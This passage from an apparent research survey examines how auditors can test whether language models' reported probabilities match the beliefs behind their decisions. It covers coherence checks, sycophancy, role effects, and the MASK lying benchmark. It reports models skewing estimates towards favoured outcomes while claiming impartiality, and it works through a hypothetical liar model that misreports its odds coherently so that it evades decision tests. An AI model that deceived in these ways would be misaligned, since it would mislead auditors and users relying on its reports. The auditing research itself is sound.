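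To learn what a model believed when it made a decision, an auditor should therefore question the same instance, meaning the model together with everything in its current conversation. The auditor can do this by asking before the model decides, but the model may then make its choice fit its answer, as may have happened in the contracts experiment by Barkan and colleagues. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's total loss was lower when its own report was in its context, so asking the question can change the behaviour the auditor wants to measure.

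Copying the conversation avoids this. The auditor lets the model reason, stops it before it decides, and makes two copies. One copy reports a probability and the other acts, and neither sees what the other wrote. Smolin and Wilder's replayed passages work this way. This method requires access to the full reasoning, which many commercial services hide. The stopping point also matters, because a report made after the model has committed to a choice may partly reflect that choice. In the grid-world study, agents' preferences sharpened around a point of commitment, and the uncertainty they reported fell near it.

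A hospital that will use a model on thousands of patients needs to know how the model usually decides, so its auditor should average over many passages of the model's reasoning instead of relying on one. But to judge whether the model lied in one conversation, or chose badly given what it believed at the time, the auditor needs the model's belief from that conversation.

Wilder's essay on whether language models have beliefs also considers models that play characters. If a model's characters act in very different ways, the model could be a platform that simulates several agents, each with its own beliefs. Or there could be one underlying agent whose beliefs stay the same whichever character it plays. Inconsistent answers would count against the coherence of a single underlying agent, but if the model simulates several agents, the answers might just come from different ones.

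### Asking the actor about the character

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 27B play the trust game, a standard economics experiment. The first player receives $10 and sends some of it to a second player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. The models took the first player's role as 50 invented people who differed in age, politics, education and personality.

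Before running the simulations, the researchers asked each model how such traits would affect the amount sent. They then compared the model's predicted ranking of groups, such as age groups, with the ranking in its own simulations. When they asked for dollar amounts, the median correlation across nine traits was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for Llama 70B and zero for Llama 8B. These correlations are rough, because a trait with only two values, such as whether someone is a US citizen, can score only 1 or −1. Explaining the game first did not help. The dollar forecasts also greatly exaggerated the effect of personality.

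The researchers then put the models' own predictions into the role-playing prompt. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 70B and from 0.40 to 1 for Llama 8B, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. So including a belief in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will use it. In repeated games, most of the models also became worse at predicting what their character would send as the predictions extended from one round ahead to six.

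Mannekote and colleagues asked for a model's general view of how people behave and compared it with the model's portrayal of particular people. An actor can have sound opinions about how anxious people handle money and still play an anxious person badly. A mismatch between the two is therefore different from a medical model reporting a 20% risk and acting as if it were 2%. The results are a good reason to distrust a model's forecasts of its own simulations, but they are weaker evidence about whether its estimate of a patient's risk guides its decision about that patient.

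### Predicting a choice without knowing the reason

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one version, the options were two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and each drug was better than the other on at least one attribute. Other versions used public policies and software. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two open models, each with more and less reasoning.

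They estimated a weight for each attribute from a training set of choices. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight times the difference in levels between the two options. For example, if efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and drug A is one level better on efficacy while drug B is two levels better on safety, then efficacy contributes 1.5 towards A and safety contributes 2 towards B. If the other attributes are equal, the formula predicts B, with safety as the reason.

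This simple formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named as its reason matched the one the formula identified only 61.0% of the time. Asking the model in a fresh conversation to score the importance of each attribute gave a similar match rate of 61.3%. Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed almost equally. The stated reason disagreed with the formula in 42% of cases when the top two attributes were this close, compared with 11% when one was clearly ahead.

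The formula, rather than the model's stated reason, might be wrong. To check, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the two disagreed and removed one attribute from the description. Removing the attribute the formula identified changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model named. So the formula was usually a better guide to what influenced the choice, but the stated reasons still carried some information. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, models named the irrelevant attribute in fewer than 1% of cases.

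These choices involved no hidden state of the world, so the models were reporting something closer to their priorities than to a credence. The result fits Yamin and colleagues' finding that models describe their own cost ratios poorly. Strong models' probability reports predict their decisions quite well. Their accounts of what they care about are less reliable, so an auditor has more reason to accept the probability reports.

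### Why the results differ

Pal and colleagues disagree with Smolin and Wilder in large part because they tested different models. Pal and colleagues' open models had 8 to about 22 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, which they also tested, dates from 2024. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models, including Gemma 3 4B, also answered less coherently and were strongly affected by framing. Their best results came from much newer models such as GPT-5.6 Terra. Capability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the stronger models Pal and colleagues tested, did worse than GPT-4o mini when users challenged its answers.

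The prompts also affect the results. Smolin and Wilder had models reason before every answer, but some of Pal and colleagues' measurements used the probability of a single-letter answer. In Sun and colleagues' tests, reasoning alone raised GPT-5.5's agreement from 87% to 98%.

The tasks also made different demands. Screening a patient requires a judgement about that patient. Betting against a market requires comparing two probabilities, and the model may back the likelier outcome instead. When a user challenges an answer, the model has to respond to someone who disagrees. Declining a question goes against a habit of answering that training may have instilled. Reports will probably predict behaviour less well where such habits are strong, and medical assistants may have some, such as deferring to a doctor. Nobody has yet run the market experiment on the newest models and had them report a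 belief and bet after the same reasoning, so it is unclear how much of that gap remains.

The studies also set different standards. A model with a consistent but unusual scale fails Pal and colleagues' betting test, which takes the stated number literally, but passes Smolin and Wilder's main test, which lets the switching point vary. The looser standard is enough for an auditor who wants to know which patients a model will send for tests, but inferring a cost ratio requires the stricter one.

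Pal and colleagues accept that their measures of confidence may all fail to capture the belief a model acts on. They also think it plausible that models have no fixed internal confidence. Either way, they recommend judging a method of asking for beliefs by both its calibration and how well its answers predict the model's actions. An auditor could compare several methods this way on a few hundred cases from the task in question before choosing one.

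## Must a model's reported probabilities agree with one another?

Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of being ill and, in a new conversation, gives the same patient a 90% chance of being healthy, which implies a 10% chance of illness. If the model is equally likely to test this patient or not, an auditor who relies on the first answer will infer that the model treats a missed illness as 4 times as bad as an unnecessary test. An auditor who relies on the second will infer 9 times. Auditors therefore have reason to check whether a model's reports are coherent, meaning that they agree with the rules of probability. This check doesn't require data on outcomes or decisions, or assumptions about the model's preferences.

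### From negation to missing information

The simplest rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Another is that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. A model that gives a patient a 10% chance of kidney disease can't also give a 15% chance of kidney disease and diabetes together. More exactly, for any two claims,

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B),

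because each side counts the cases where both claims are true twice.

The law of iterated expectation concerns facts the model hasn't seen. Suppose the record leaves out a patient's blood pressure, and the model puts the chance that it is high at 50%. The model puts the chance of illness at 40% if the pressure is high and 10% if it isn't. Without the reading, its estimate of the chance of illness should be the weighted average, 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%.

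Yamin and colleagues ran this check on the four models and four diagnoses from their decision tests. They asked each model for the probability of illness with one fact withheld, the probability of illness for each range of values that fact might take, and the probability of each range. Separate estimates rarely fit together perfectly, so they also trained ordinary statistical predictors on the reference probabilities for comparison. The language models' discrepancies were typically much larger than the predictors', and no model was consistently best. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check.

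### A Dutch book

An agent that bet at its stated odds could be made to lose money for certain if its probabilities were incoherent. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. It should then be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if the claim is true, and $0.50 for a ticket that returns $1 if the claim is false. The two tickets cost $1.10 together, and exactly one of them will pay, so the model loses 10 cents whatever happens. If its probabilities added up to 0.9 instead, someone could buy both tickets from it for 90 cents and collect a dollar.

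A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities allows a Dutch book if and only if no single probability distribution fits them all. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using his theorem to evaluate models, because an auditor can apply it without knowing which events happened.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure incoherence. They calculate the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked, counting each $1 ticket as a dollar. In the example above, the profit is 5 cents, which matches the correction needed to make the reports coherent, moving each by 0.05 to 0.55 and 0.45. The profit only measures incoherence and does not predict how the model would bet. Pal and colleagues found that models often bet against their own forecasts.

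### How large the errors are

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tested the probabilities that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models gave for 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. The models' answers broke the rules of probability in much the same pattern as people's do. Larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

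Zhu and Griffiths favour the explanation that the models pull every estimate towards one half, although a certain kind of random noise would also fit their data. Suppose a model reports 0.1 plus 0.8 times its credence. Its reports for a claim and its negation will still add up to 1, because the two errors cancel, but its reports for three mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes will add up to 1.1. A credence of 2% becomes a report of about 12%, so if the model switches actions at that point, an auditor will infer a cost ratio of about 8 when the real one is 49. Checking negations alone would not reveal the error.

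In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) found a similar pattern in Jev, a "typed-decision" model that answers a question with a probability instead of text. They gave it 160 items, each of which fits exactly one of three labels, and asked about each label separately. Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation should add up to 1, but the total was off by 0.064 on average. Random variation between repeated answers would explain only 0.013 of that. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 instead of 1.

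For comparison, the researchers tested Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. When they read the probability it gave to "yes" as its first word, it missed by 0.293 and rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it wrote out its probabilities, it missed by 0.122 and tended to accept both. The direction of the error depended on how the researchers read the model's answer, so some of the incoherence comes from the method of measurement.

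The newest models vary widely in how coherent their probabilities are. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, on the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave 40.0% to a small fall, 38.3% to a small rise and 81.7% to one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.3%. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to forecast more accurately, although accuracy varied much less than coherence.

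### One conversation or several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about future events in 30 sets of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers to more than half the sets broke the rule being tested, for almost every model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Andrews and Sarkar saw the same effect with GPT-OSS-120B, whose incoherence almost vanished when they asked all 14 questions about a stock at once.

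A model that can see its earlier answers can make its later ones consistent with them. Coherence within one chat therefore shows that the model knows the rules of probability and can apply them, but not that it held those probabilities before anyone asked. Results from separate chats are more relevant to an auditor who asks for beliefs in one chat and decisions in another.

Those results need a correction for noise. If a model's repeated reports have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, as in Yamin and colleagues' experiments, the sum of its reports for a claim and its negation will differ from 100% by about 11 points on average, even without bias. Averaging repeated answers would remove most of that error, but it would not have helped much with GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five passes 95% of the time.

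### Changing a belief in the light of evidence

Coherence also applies to how a model updates its beliefs on new evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of illness and says that a certain test comes back positive for 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of illness, 1 to 4, by 90/30. After a positive result the odds are 3 to 4, so the model should report about 43%. If it reports 60%, its answers are inconsistent.

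In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of gap for several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some produced updates close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. In the example, the true chance after a positive test might be 60%, and the model might judge such patients well but misjudge how often the test gives false alarms. Changing its final answer to 43% would then make its probabilities more consistent with one another, but the answer would be less accurate.

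This is compatible with a theorem Zhu and Griffiths cite, that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. The theorem does not guarantee that an auditor will find that set by trusting the model's starting figures and recalculating the rest. An auditor who repairs incoherent reports also risks replacing the number that guides the model's decisions with one the model never uses.

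Reasoning helps when the prompt supplies the necessary figures. Filbry and colleagues gave models invented proteins to classify, along with all the relevant probabilities. Without reasoning, the models' updates soon deviated widely from Bayes' rule. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as an exact Bayesian calculation did.

### Contradictions in plain answers

Models look much more consistent when researchers examine their positions instead of their reported probabilities. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose clear questions with high stakes or an obvious good answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another model then grouped the replies so that no single agent could sincerely hold positions from two different groups.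 All 20 replies expressed the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

The researchers also tested versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on narrow material. When asked who it was, the original model took the same position every time. A version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Another version was trained on details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often said it was Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?"

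Researchers use such models as model organisms, which are models with a known flaw on which others can test detection methods. A lie detector that fails on one of these models may have failed only because the model had no stable belief to contradict. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored consistency in the two cases where Graham and colleagues tried it.

The good results for ordinary models do not conflict with the Dutch books. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 20% in one conversation and 35% in another. Both answers imply that the patient is probably healthy, and Graham and colleagues' method would treat them as compatible, but the inferred cost ratio would fall from 4 to less than 2. They also warn that a model with a low incoherence score may still be incoherent.

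### A choice that exists only in the model's memory

A model's answers can also stay consistent while its underlying state changes. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model secretly picked one of ten numbers or objects and answered yes-or-no questions from a second model. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the first model what it had picked.

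The choice changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o named a new number after 43% of turns, yet there was always some number that fitted all its visible answers. The choices stayed fixed only when the researchers wrote them into the conversation.

The models may not have picked a number until someone asked for it. That would be a serious problem for an auditor who assumed that a model had a fixed plan it hadn't stated. It is less serious for a medical estimate, because the patient's record stays in the conversation and the model can work out a similar probability from it each time, whereas nothing in the conversation determines a secret number. Luo and colleagues also tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

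Training affected a small Qwen model's hidden choice of number and its visible answers separately. After training with one method, the model changed its number after 14% of turns, down from 37%, but still contradicted itself openly in every game. Another method cut the share of games with open contradictions to 14%, but the model still changed its number after 32% of turns.

### What a failure means

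An ideal agent's credences are coherent, so if a model's reported probabilities conflict by more than noise would produce, an auditor can conclude that at least one of them is not a credence such an agent would act on. This is a strong reason not to use whichever number is most convenient when calculating values.

Some of a model's reports can still be usable when they contradict one another, because an agent can sincerely act on incoherent beliefs. A model might report 20% for "ill" and 90% for "healthy" and base every decision on the 20%. Its reports about illness would then pass the sufficiency and monotonicity tests and give the right cost ratio. If several forms of the question explain the decisions equally well, the evidence supports only a range, such as a cost ratio between 4 and 9.

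If a model's reported probabilities contradict one another, that doesn't necessarily mean it is lying. The cause may be noise, the wording of the question or trouble putting an estimate into words. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule more closely than their stated beliefs did in the early rounds of a game.

### What a pass means

A model passes if all its reports are consistent with a single probability distribution. Passing rules out some distortions that the decision tests miss. For example, the invented model that reports the square root of its credence passes both decision tests, even though it reports 20% when its credence is 4%. If it applied the same rule to the chance that the patient is healthy, it would report 98% instead of 96%, and the two reports would add up to 118%.

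A careful liar would avoid that mistake. Suppose a model deliberately triples the odds of illness in everything it reports. In the blood-pressure example, it could answer as follows.

| Question | Credence it acts on | Probability it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Is the blood pressure high? | 50% | 60% |
| Is the patient ill, if it is high? | 40% | 67% |
| Is the patient ill, if it is not high? | 10% | 25% |
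| Is the patient ill? | 25% | 50% |

The reports are coherent, since 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25% is 50%. To keep them coherent, the liar also has to exaggerate the chance of high blood pressure, because illness and high blood pressure go together. If it reported the true 50% chance of high blood pressure, the weighted average would be 46%, four points below the reported chance of illness, and a gap that small is easy to mistake for noise. The coherent reports would also pass both decision tests, as any reports that multiply the true odds by a constant would, and the auditor would infer a cost ratio three times too low.

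## How far do wording, a user's opinion and an assigned role move a reported belief?

A model may give a different probability for the same patient if the auditor rephrases the question, a user has offered an opinion, or the developer has assigned it a role. How much this harms an audit depends on whether the influence changes only the reported probability or also the model's decision.

Suppose a model treats a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm, so it starts testing when its credence that the patient is ill reaches 10%. Then a user says, "I think he's ill." The remark might double the odds of illness that the model reports, the odds it acts on, or both.

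| What the remark doubles | Reported probability at which testing starts | Cost ratio the auditor infers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reported odds | 18% | 4.5 |
| Both the reported odds and the odds acted on | 10% | 9 |
| Only the odds acted on | 5% | 18 |

If the model's reported belief and its decisions move together, it tests more patients than before, perhaps wrongly. But its reports still describe the belief behind its decisions in that conversation, so the auditor gets the right cost ratio. If only one moves, the ratio is wrong by a factor of two.

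An auditor can check for this by collecting reports and decisions with and without the remark and computing the cost ratio for each condition. If the two ratios agree, the report has probably changed in step with the belief. If they differ, either the report and the decision no longer reflect the same belief, or the remark has changed the model's preferences, for example by making it less likely to contradict the user. Few experiments have collected all four sets of answers, and most have measured only what models say.

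### Wording and answer format

When an auditor asks for the belief in a separate context window, rewording the question can change the report but not the decision, so wording effects are always of the harmful kind. They are often modest in strong models. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two equivalent ways and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the answers, though correlations that high could still occur if one wording doubled the odds for every patient. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that changing the scale or a few words mattered less than asking for verbal expressions of confidence, and that models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable.

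The answer scale also affects the confidence a model reports. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Just three numbers made up between 78% and 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. The models also adapted poorly to unusual scales. On a scale from 60 to 100, their ratings still clustered near the top, even though 90 is only three quarters of the way up that scale.

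Rounding like this can make an honest model fail the sufficiency test. If it acts on a credence of 8% for some patients and 12% for others but reports 10% for all of them, its decisions will contain information that its reports leave out. Dai and Wang got somewhat more informative ratings with a scale from 0 to 20. That scale may suit a model rating its own answers, where most ratings are high, but it would be a poor choice for rare illnesses. Its lowest rating above zero is 5%, so an auditor could not measure a cost ratio above 19.

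Reading the probability of the model's words instead of asking for a number makes the problem worse. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) changed only the text before answers that five open models had already given. The average probability of an answer's words was 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced it, but 0.149 after a bare question. The ranking of the answers also changed, so rescaling the probabilities would not fix the problem. A chat model might start its reply to a bare question with a full sentence, which would make a short answer improbable even if the model was sure of the fact.

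Reported confidence also depends on whose answer the model is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) placed the same answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. According to Kim and Kang's summary, a chat model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. An auditor should therefore ask the model how likely the patient is to be ill, not how confident it is in its diagnosis.

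Question order matters less when each question is asked in its own conversation, because the model can't adjust later answers to match earlier ones. The order of multiple-choice options can also affect the answer, so *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only questions that a model still answered correctly after the options were swapped.

### Permission to abstain

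Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show how much a result can depend on whether a model may decline to choose. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each of 24 models. The stated ranking came from asking the model which of two values it preferred, and the revealed ranking came from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

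When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the questions about values, but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, so the stated ranking was based only on comparisons where the model took a side. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, many abstained most of the time, and the correlation often fell to around zero or below.

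This experiment asked the models for preferences, not probabilities, so its figures don't measure how well belief reports match decisions. The effect of leaving cases out does carry over, though. If a medical model is allowed to answer "I can't estimate that", it may well do so for borderline patients. Its remaining reports would probably match its decisions better, but the auditor would lose the patients who best show where the model switches actions. Abstaining is also less necessary with probabilities, because a model can express uncertainty about a patient by choosing a number in the middle.

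### A user's opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear. The usual explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, and people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. But a user's opinion can also be evidence. Suppose the user is a nurse who says "I think he's ill" about 60% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. Her remark should double the odds of illness, so a model with a credence of 20% should move to 33%. If it moves to 50%, it has given her remark too much weight.

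Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate flattery from this kind of updating. They asked models for the probability of an outcome in three versions of a prompt. One contained no opinion, one said a named stranger believed the outcome would occur, and one said "I believe" it would. The outcomes included how a negotiation would end and whether an action was moral. The table applies their average shifts, measured in log-odds, to a starting probability of 20%.

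| Model | No opinion | Stranger's opinion | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 21% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 26% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20% | 19% | 44% |

GPT-4o mini responded to anyone's opinion, while the tiny Llama model responded almost only to the user's. Flattery may not explain all of the difference between the last two columns, because a user may know more about the case than a stranger does.

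Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each answer departed from Bayes' rule, given the model's own prior probability and its estimates of how likely the evidence was. The user's opinion usually increased the error when a model had overreacted to the evidence and usually reduced it when the model had underreacted. In the second case, the opinion moved the answer in the right direction, but for no good reason. However, the calculation gives the opinion no weight as evidence, so it would count even a sensible response to the nurse as a departure. To judge whether a model gives testimony fair weight, an auditor would also need to ask how often such a person says "he's ill" about ill patients and about healthy ones.

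*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) suggests that much apparent flattery in stronger models is excessive trust in whatever the prompt contains. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference, which is hard to explain if they were hiding their real view to please the user.

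The experiment recorded only answers, so it doesn't show whether the model's belief changed. If the belief did change, the model's decisions may change too, and its report would still be a fair yardstick for that conversation. But a habit of repeating claims from the prompt, no matter who will read the answer, would produce the same result and might not affect decisions at all.

A model may also resist a user's suggestion because it is stubborn. When Shapira and colleagues included questions where the suggested answer was right, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. For suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. A stubborn model is easier to audit because its reports are steadier, but it may also ignore correct suggestions from a user such as a nurse.

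The shifts can be large even in current models. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability of events such as the approval by 2040 of a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease. In some prompts, the user claimed to work in the field and to be either hopeful or doubtful. When the user was doubtful, versions of Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates by 22% to 34% of their original value. When the user was hopeful, the models closed only 1% to 7% of the gap between their estimates and 100%. An estimate of 60% would therefore fall by 13 to 20 points or rise by at most 3. The researchers chose questions whose answers had shifted in earlier tests, so typical shifts are probably smaller. Some movement was also reasonable, given the users' claimed expertise.

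### Questions and tasks

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured sycophancy in ordinary prose. They wrote prompts about 349 claims in which the user seemed more or less convinced, removed any prompt that offered new evidence, and had other language models estimate the credence that each reply expressed. They then fitted the line

log[*c* / (1 − *c*)] = *α* + *β* × log[*v* / (1 − *v*)],

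where *v* is the user's apparent credence in a claim and *c* is the credence in the model's reply. A *β* of zero means that the user's view has no effect.

When users asked questions, *β* was 0.01 for Claude Fable 5, 0.07 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.28 for GLM-5.2. When users set a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a notice based on it, the figures rose to 0.19, 0.18 and 0.70. All 18 models deferred more when given such a task. The researchers counted only tasks where the claim's truth mattered, so the models had good reason to correct it.

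Suppose GLM-5.2 would express a credence of 20% to a user who seemed undecided. If the user seemed 90% sure, it would express about 32% when answering a question but about 54% when carrying out a task. Auditors usually ask for a belief as a question and for a decision as a task, so a doctor's opinion that appears in both prompts may shift the decision much more than the reported belief. If the gap between 32% and 54% carried over to medical decisions, the inferred cost ratio would be about 2.5 times too high. However, the model might not act on the credence it expresses in a written notice, and the exact scores depend on which models act as judges.

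An auditor can't correct for sycophancy by subtracting a fixed amount, because its direction can depend on how firmly the user speaks. In one condition that *SWAY* (2026) tested, Claude Opus's sycophancy score fell from 0.21 for tentative wording to −0.32 for the firmest, meaning the firmest wording pushed the model away from the user's view.

### Estimates that depend on what the model wants

A user's remark can also shift the probability a model reports by engaging the model's own values. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, although the company's name should hardly affect the answer. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI.

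In another test, a user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that a good cause would receive money if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. A model that ignored the donation would land on the favoured side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the favoured side about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. Claude models often revised their estimates until they crossed the threshold, while stating in their reasoning that they were being impartial.

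This is a particular problem for an auditor trying to infer values, because the method treats the report as a measure of belief alone. A model that gives great weight to avoiding missed illnesses might, deliberately or not, exaggerate the odds of illness in its reports but not in its decisions. The auditor would then underestimate that weight.

### Roles and long conversations

Developers often assign a role in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied the effect of such roles by having models play historical characters. They tested false claims that the characters would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether, which Darwin presumably accepted. They wrote each claim into the conversation as the model's own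 statement, then either challenged it or asked a further question whose answer depended on it.

After training on 300 in-character answers per character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98% of the time. But it used only 35% of the character's false claims in its later reasoning and defended only 14% of them when challenged, compared with 65% of the true claims that the character would also have accepted. It often took back a claim without dropping the character. After more intensive character training, which included having the model describe itself as the character, it defended 62% of the false claims and used 70% in later reasoning. A light role therefore seems to change what a model says more than whether it defends the claim or reasons from it, while deeper training seems to change both. Probes of the models' internal activations broadly supported this distinction.

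Training can also instil a belief without assigning a character. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to believe they were worthless or worthy. The beliefs persisted in all 30 combinations of model and setting tested, including settings with other roles. In most sets of models, those trained to believe they were worthless were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own.

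A long conversation can change a model's answers without anyone assigning it a role or retraining it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured actions as well as answers, which is unusual. They recorded models' positions on moral dilemmas, safety questions and political issues, and their choices in tasks where each option implied a position. Then they had the models debate, face persuasion or read long texts, and tested them again.

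| Model and activity | Stated positions that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |

On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, debate moved GPT-5 an average of 29 points away from its original side and Claude Sonnet 4 an average of 19. Their actions changed too, though GPT-5's changed less than its words and Claude's changed more. Grok 4's words and actions changed at similar rates, but not necessarily on the same questions. Most of the questions were about values, so the figures may not apply to beliefs about a patient's risk of illness.

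The gap also depended on when the researchers measured it. During persuasion, stated positions changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. An auditor who tests a model after two exchanges may get a different result from one who tests it after ten. Removing the most relevant sentences from a long text did not reliably reduce its effect, so it would be hard to prevent the drift by deleting a few passages.

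### What an auditor can do

When an auditor asks for the belief and the decision in separate contexts, the model doesn't see the opinions, roles and earlier exchanges it would encounter in use, unless they copy the whole conversation into both. Copying takes more compute, because the model has to process the conversation again for every question.

Matched wording means giving the model the same patient record, user remarks and role when asking for its belief and when asking for its decision, so that each can affect both. The result then applies only to that setting, so a hospital that uses a model in five roles may need five audits. The user's remarks may still affect the belief and the decision unequally, because models defer more when doing tasks than when answering questions. The auditor should therefore repeat at least part of the audit without those remarks.

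Repeated samples reduce random variation, but only paraphrases can reveal the effect of a particular wording. Suppose repeated answers to one wording have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the averages for different wordings have a standard deviation of 6. Asking one version of a question 25 times leaves a typical error of about 6.3 points. Asking five versions five times each also takes 25 queries but reduces the error to about 3.3 points. The latent belief that Smolin and Wilder infer also draws on several kinds of question, but fitting it requires a separate set of cases.

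With 200 patients and five versions, sampling the report and the decision five times each requires 10,000 answers. Repeating everything without the user's remark doubles the total to 20,000. An auditor with a smaller budget could first compare the versions on a few dozen patients and drop those that make no difference. Where the remaining versions still give different results, the auditor should report a range of cost ratios, because an average would hide the uncertainty.

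## Do models report their beliefs truthfully when they have a reason not to?

In strategic misreporting, a model states a belief other than the one it acts on because the false report serves a goal. A rewording or a user's remark can also shift a model's reported probability, even when the model gains nothing from the shift. Asking again in different words and averaging the answers won't remove strategic misreporting, because the model has the same reason to misreport each time.

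### Lies judged against belief

Ren and colleagues released the MASK benchmark in March 2025 to measure how often models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Most of its 1,500 scenarios are about a fact that anyone can check. In some, the model has to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, produce false statistics, or stand by an untrue statement it made earlier. In others, the system prompt gives the model a fact in private and encourages it to tell the user something else.

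The researchers compare each statement the model makes under pressure with its answers to neutral questions about the same fact. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard for the benchmark, gives the example of asking whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that says no should also agree that woolly mammoths are extinct.

Another language model reads every reply and extracts the position it takes. The tested model counts as honest if its statement under pressure matches its neutral belief, as lying if the two differ, and as evasive if it avoids a clear position under pressure. If its neutral answers conflict, it counts as having no belief. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

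The headline honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasions and missing beliefs both raise it. The table shows how much this affects the scores of four of the models in the original study.

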